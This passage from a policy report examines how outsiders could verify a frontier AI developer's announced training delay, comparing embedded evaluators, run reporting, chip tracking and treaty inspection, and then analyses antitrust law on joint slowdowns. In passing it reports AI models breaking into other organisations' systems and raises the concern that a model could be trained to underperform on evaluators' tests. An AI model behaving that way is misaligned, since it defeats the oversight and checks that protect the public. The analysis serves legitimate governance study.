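Anthropic's postponement of its next model's pretraining from November to January shows how little an outsider can confirm.

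| What Anthropic says | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining was due to start in November | Partly: its October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, but not the original date |
| Pretraining will start in January at the earliest | No: a later release would show that the run had happened, but not when it began |
| No particular incident caused the delay | No, unless an employee or a later disclosure contradicted it |
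| More than 100 additional technical employees are moving to safety work | Partly: so many people could hardly keep a false claim secret |
| Smaller experiments will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay | No |
| The delay will last longer if safety progress is unsatisfactory | No: there is no published standard |

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company did not name the model or give a launch date, so outsiders have no public schedule to compare with what happens. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, which gives Anthropic a reason not to invent a delay. But the risk of a lawsuit would not expose a company that presented an unavoidable delay, perhaps caused by late chips, as a choice. To rule this out, someone independent would need to have seen the company's plan before the announcement.

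Outsiders would also find it hard to check the reason for ending the delay. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that a condition for relaxing limits on AI should accurately reflect the danger and be easy to verify, but that these aims usually conflict. Anthropic will decide for itself whether its progress is good enough. It knows its models best, so its judgement may be accurate, but nobody outside can verify it. A fixed date is easy to verify but might arrive before the safeguards are ready.

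### What METR has seen at Anthropic

Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is the remedy closest to use. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and they can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Another evaluator, the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

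METR's main published findings about Anthropic come from an older, separate arrangement. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and could redact anything that was not public. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

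They could still publish their main conclusions. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though with considerable uncertainty.

The evaluators have also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's published evidence inadequate. For example, a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed its early-warning threshold for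 automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

Neither of the November reports can confirm the delay, because METR's data ended in October. Benchmark scores would not settle the matter either, because even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, a pace of 1.9 would fall only to about 1.7, well within METR's margin of error. The embedded team could do better by checking planning documents and computer logs. It could also work quickly, and in the repeated game described earlier, early detection makes restraint much easier to sustain. An 11-week study like the one in the autumn would take almost twice as long as the delay.

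"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is strong for a general audit, where a small team must choose what to read, but weaker for a narrow question such as whether a particular training run has begun.

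METR is also reasonably independent. It relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. The larger problem is that evaluators don't yet have similar access at Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI has promised it, but Anthropic can learn little about a rival's pace until evaluators have that access.

### Reporting runs and tracking chips

Governments could also require companies to report large training runs. Regulators usually define "large" by the number of calculations, or floating-point operations, used in training. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission when training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

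If developers had to report when their runs began, a regulator could confirm that Anthropic's run began in January, provided the company reported honestly. To confirm a delay, the regulator would also need the company's plan in advance. Reporting would not reveal a run that a company concealed, just as the Montreal Protocol's official figures did not include hidden factories.

Governments could check the reports by tracking chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits built into the hardware. One such limit, an offline licence, would let a chip work only until the licence expired. The register would show who could run large training jobs, and the licences could stop unauthorised ones. But some of the mechanisms are not ready,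 according to the paper, particularly those that require hardware changes.

Knowing where chips are is not enough to tell what they are being used for. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, and power consumption can suggest how busy it is, but serving customers also takes a lot of power. Barnett therefore wants monitors that can tell training apart from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. If governments did not trust the monitors, they might have to let rival inspectors see every job the chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but they would lose all the useful work those chips were doing.

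A complete stop would be easier to verify than a slowdown, because unplugged chips can't train anything, while a company that has slowed down may still legitimately be training smaller models and updating old ones.

### Treaty inspection

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would put a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of the rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, took about four times that much computing.

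Any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a hidden group of 16 would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone trying to build a forbidden model quickly would need many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

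Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, at least at first. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use, demanding inspections of suspicious sites and encouraging whistleblowers. This is the only proposal that would bind developers in both countries and search for secret projects.

It is also the furthest from use. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and military sites might stay closed to inspectors. Finke assumes a pessimistic case in which no signatory acting alone can halt another's AI development. A country's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation.

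| Remedy | What it could detect | What it could miss | State of readiness, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Plans, starting dates, staff moves, unreleased models | Work at companies without evaluators | In use at Anthropic, promised elsewhere |
| Reports of large runs | Runs that companies declare | Concealed runs and small experiments | Partly law in the EU |
| Chip registers and monitors | Large groups of chips and, eventually, what they are doing | Smuggled chips and better algorithms | Registers proposed, some hardware not ready |
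| Treaty inspection | Large runs in any member country, including some secret ones | Small sites, closed military sites, research on paper | A draft without government backing |

### Progress without a large training run

METR's findings illustrate a weakness in every remedy that counts chips or calculations. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a regulator who watched only training compute could have missed the doubling of the company's pace.

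Finke makes the same point about treaties, arguing that a cap on computing would not pause progress because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. By his estimates of algorithmic progress, a model that took those 16 hidden chips two years to train could, a year later, take them between 12 days and eight months.

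Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett suggests that officials could regularly interview leading researchers, but some researchers might move to countries that do not cooperate, and officials would learn less from interviews as AI systems took over the research.

Amodei would rather limit the capability of AI models than the computing used to train them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would avoid part of the problem, because the limit would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs. But he proposes no specific values for the limit. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models and confidence that a company had not trained one to score badly on their tests.

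### When safety work also makes a model better

Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, but an inspector may struggle to distinguish that from work to make models more capable. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to customers and to the company's own engineers.

The staff moves raise the same problem, because many of these employees come from teams that usually make models more capable. METR could check that they had joined safety projects, but it would also have to judge whether the projects advanced the next model. Evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on a list of exempt work and reviewing unclear cases, though a company would still know more than the evaluators about where a project might lead.

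### The cost of opening the books

The records that would best prove a slowdown are also valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot share publicly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report on similar grounds. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

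The argument is reasonable when the question is why a company is moving faster, but much weaker when the question is whether a training run has begun. Competitors could not learn how to train a model from the sentence "pretraining had not started by 31 December". The embedded team's narrower redaction rules would probably allow METR to publish such a sentence. A rival might still benefit from knowing that Anthropic was behind, but Anthropic has already announced that.

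Checks between countries would have more serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could lead to leaks of sensitive information, and a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would worry the US government far more than METR does. Better monitoring hardware could reduce the need for people on site, but it is not yet available.

Evaluators could instead share the full evidence with officials and publish only their conclusions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see what METR could not publish. A rival company deciding whether to keep its own promise to slow down would still see only the published conclusions, and would have to trust whoever reached them.

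## Does competition law let AI developers agree to slow down?

Even if evaluators could confirm that every developer had slowed down, the companies would still need legal permission to agree to it. Rivals that agree to produce less or improve more slowly are usually forming a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Within a week, subscribers sued his company and three rivals over it.

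### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn a few types of agreement "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

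If two AI companies design a safety test together but each still decides when to release its models, a court would probably ask whether the test helps customers more than it weakens competition. If the companies instead agree that neither will train a new model before March, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output and find it illegal without weighing its benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly contrasts a joint slowdown with joint spending on safety research by companies that still set their own timetables.

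Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work also make it legally risky. Companies need clear commitments, a way to check on each other and consequences for anyone who defects, and a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed. In the repeated game described earlier, the same conditions help firms to hold back dangerous models and to keep prices high.

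A company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. Felstead therefore expects company lawyers to advise against some agreements that a court might have allowed.

### Is safety a defence?

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had provisionally chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce inferior work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The lower courts had not examined how likely the danger was, because they considered it irrelevant.

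This is a difficult precedent for AI developers. The usual argument for a joint slowdown, that competition pushes companies to take risks, is close to the one the engineers made. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But unsafe bridges also endanger people outside the sale, and the Court refused to make an exception for large projects that affect public safety. AI developers would have to persuade judges that the scale of the danger changes the legal question.

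The ruling leaves room for narrower rules. The engineers' ban covered both simple and complicated projects, and the Court said the society could ask for permission to adopt a guideline aimed only at deceptively low bids. By analogy, developers could probably defend a limit on models that had failed a specific safety test more easily than a general slowdown.

Some antitrust specialists don't want judges or officials to weigh safety against competition at all. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that allowing this would lead people to ask for exceptions for many other social goals. This worry is reasonable, given that American carmakers allegedly agreed to delay pollution controls while claiming the delay was technically necessary.

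### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies made most of their agreement in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also allege that the coordination had begun to take shape months earlier (Eastman 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). They claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

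The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The executives endorsed the idea of pacing but did not publicly agree on a speed, a date or a limit on training. The only promise a rival explicitly matched was to admit evaluators, which does not reduce anyone's output. Companies may lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own reason to pause after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

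The harm is also hard to prove. Subscribers would have to show that they would otherwise have had better models, yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, and Google released four Gemini 4 models over the next two months. The damages might be modest too. If 10 million subscribers paid 20 dollars a month and lost 5 per cent of the value for three months, they would lose 30 million dollars, or 90 million after tripling. A six-week delay might cost Anthropic far more, 1.1 to 2.7 billion dollars a quarter, so on these invented figures the lawsuit would deter a slowdown less than competition would.

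The plaintiffs still have a chance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can ask for records of those talks. They may also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic published compatible plans on the same day in November.

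In the same district, Judge Noël Wise recently allowed a case to continue in which consumers accuse Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of cutting memory chip production together. The manufacturers replied that competitors naturally watch each other like hawks, but Wise thought the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The chip buyers could also point to prices that had risen by 171.8 per cent in a year, while AI subscribers have no comparable price rise to cite.

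The AI case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). A judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the claims are strong enough to proceed.

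The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to companies setting the pace of AI development by private agreement, and warned that AI "could kill us all" if such agreements controlled its safety.

The developers face the opposite demand in a state court in San Francisco, where four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a judge on 12 November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order seems unlikely, but it would bind all five companies without any agreement between them.

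### What officials have offered

Amodei suggested that the government could mediate safety talks between companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

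Officials have mostly been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use both to keep competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one.

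Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said that companies could deliver safe products without coordinating, and that the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Kanter is probably right about sharing information on threats. But his answer does not help a company that thinks it can't slow down unless its rivals do.

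Woodward was considering an update to a statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies had assured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software and ways to block it, with little antitrust risk. Such information reveals little about a company's prices, output or strategy. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted the sharing of such information from antitrust law, so there is a precedent for a narrow security exemption. Neither measure covered agreements between companies on how fast to develop their products.

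Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department under its business-review procedure and learn whether the department currently intends to challenge it. This can be quick, as in March 2020, when the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A favourable letter would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing, although a judge might find its reasoning persuasive. That is a serious gap, because the first antitrust case over pacing came from subscribers.

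Companies have had little general guidance either. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026 but had published nothing by July, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, and their most common view was that official guidance would help.

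### Which agreements are risky?

The table ranks possible arrangements roughly from the safest to the riskiest under American law.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies obey a law that limits training | Very low | They are complying with the law, not agreeing with each other |
| Each company pauses by its own decision | Low | There is no agreement |
| Companies share data on incidents and attacks | Low | It resembles the sharing covered in 2014 |
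| Companies design common safety tests | Low to moderate | Tests can help customers, but also shut out competitors |
| Each company hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate to high | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
| Companies agree when to release models | High | They limit what customers can buy |
| Companies agree to limit training | High | They limit output and innovation directly |

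Common tests become legally riskier if developers also agree not to release a model that fails. A company that helps set the pass mark could then influence when a rival's product reaches customers. Developers could reduce the risk if an independent body set the standard and each company made its own release decisions.

Embedded evaluators are fairly safe legally because each company can admit them without promising its rivals anything. But exchanging detailed plans can be an antitrust problem, since competitors can use the information to coordinate. An evaluator who tells rivals only whether a company has kept to a limit, and nothing about its progress, would reduce both the legal risk and the danger of a closer race.

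The second step of Amodei's September plan, joint limits on the rate of progress, falls mostly in the table's last two rows. Holland & Knight mentions computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI as possible subjects of such limits. These limits would slow the industry the most, but they also carry the most legal risk.

A public offer to slow down if others do is harder to classify. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The FTC has treated similar offers about prices as illegal invitations to collude. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. An offer made openly to governments as well as rivals, for safety reasons, is easier to defend, but a cautious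 lawyer would still worry that it resembles an invitation to collude.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission relied on this provision to fine Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning, including by agreeing to smaller tanks for the cleaning fluid. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. A joint limit on AI training would fit the prohibition at least as well as the carmakers' agreement did.

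European law also makes an explicit exception for agreements that restrict competition, if they improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 2000 the Commission approved an agreement among most European manufacturers to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines. It took account of buyers' savings on electricity and the reduction in pollution.

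An agreement that every AI model must have certain safeguards would resemble the washing-machine case, because customers would get better products. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, since customers would wait longer for new models and most of the benefit might go to people who never buy one. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exception, and if they get it wrong the Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

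### Why the CFC makers and the biologists had less trouble

The Montreal Protocol cut CFC output across the whole industry, and scarcity pushed up prices. It would have been illegal for the producers to do this by themselves, but governments set the limits. The EPA divided the American quota among producers according to how much each had made in 1986, so no company had to negotiate its share with a rival. DuPont's promise to stop production altogether went further than the treaty, but DuPont announced it alone.

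The companies did cooperate on testing the toxicity of substitutes. In the Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing, which began around the end of 1987, they shared the cost of studies on chemicals such as HFC-134a instead of each paying for much the same long animal studies. Every participant could use the results, and each still decided what to manufacture, how much to charge and when to start selling. The cooperation probably brought new products to market sooner, so it was much easier to defend than an agreement to hold products back.

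AI developers could copy this division of work by pooling safety tests and leaving governments to limit training. But American officials who reject both an antitrust exemption and a legal limit on pace leave companies without a legally safe way to slow down together. Felstead thinks an act of Congress requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, but sees no sign that one is imminent.

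Competition law was hardly relevant to the biologists of 1974. Someone might have based an antitrust complaint on the European suspicion that the Americans were running a "closed shop", but the laboratories were not selling competing products. That changed within a few years. If Genentech and its competitors had agreed in 1977 to delay making insulin in bacteria, their legal position would have been much like that of AI developers now.
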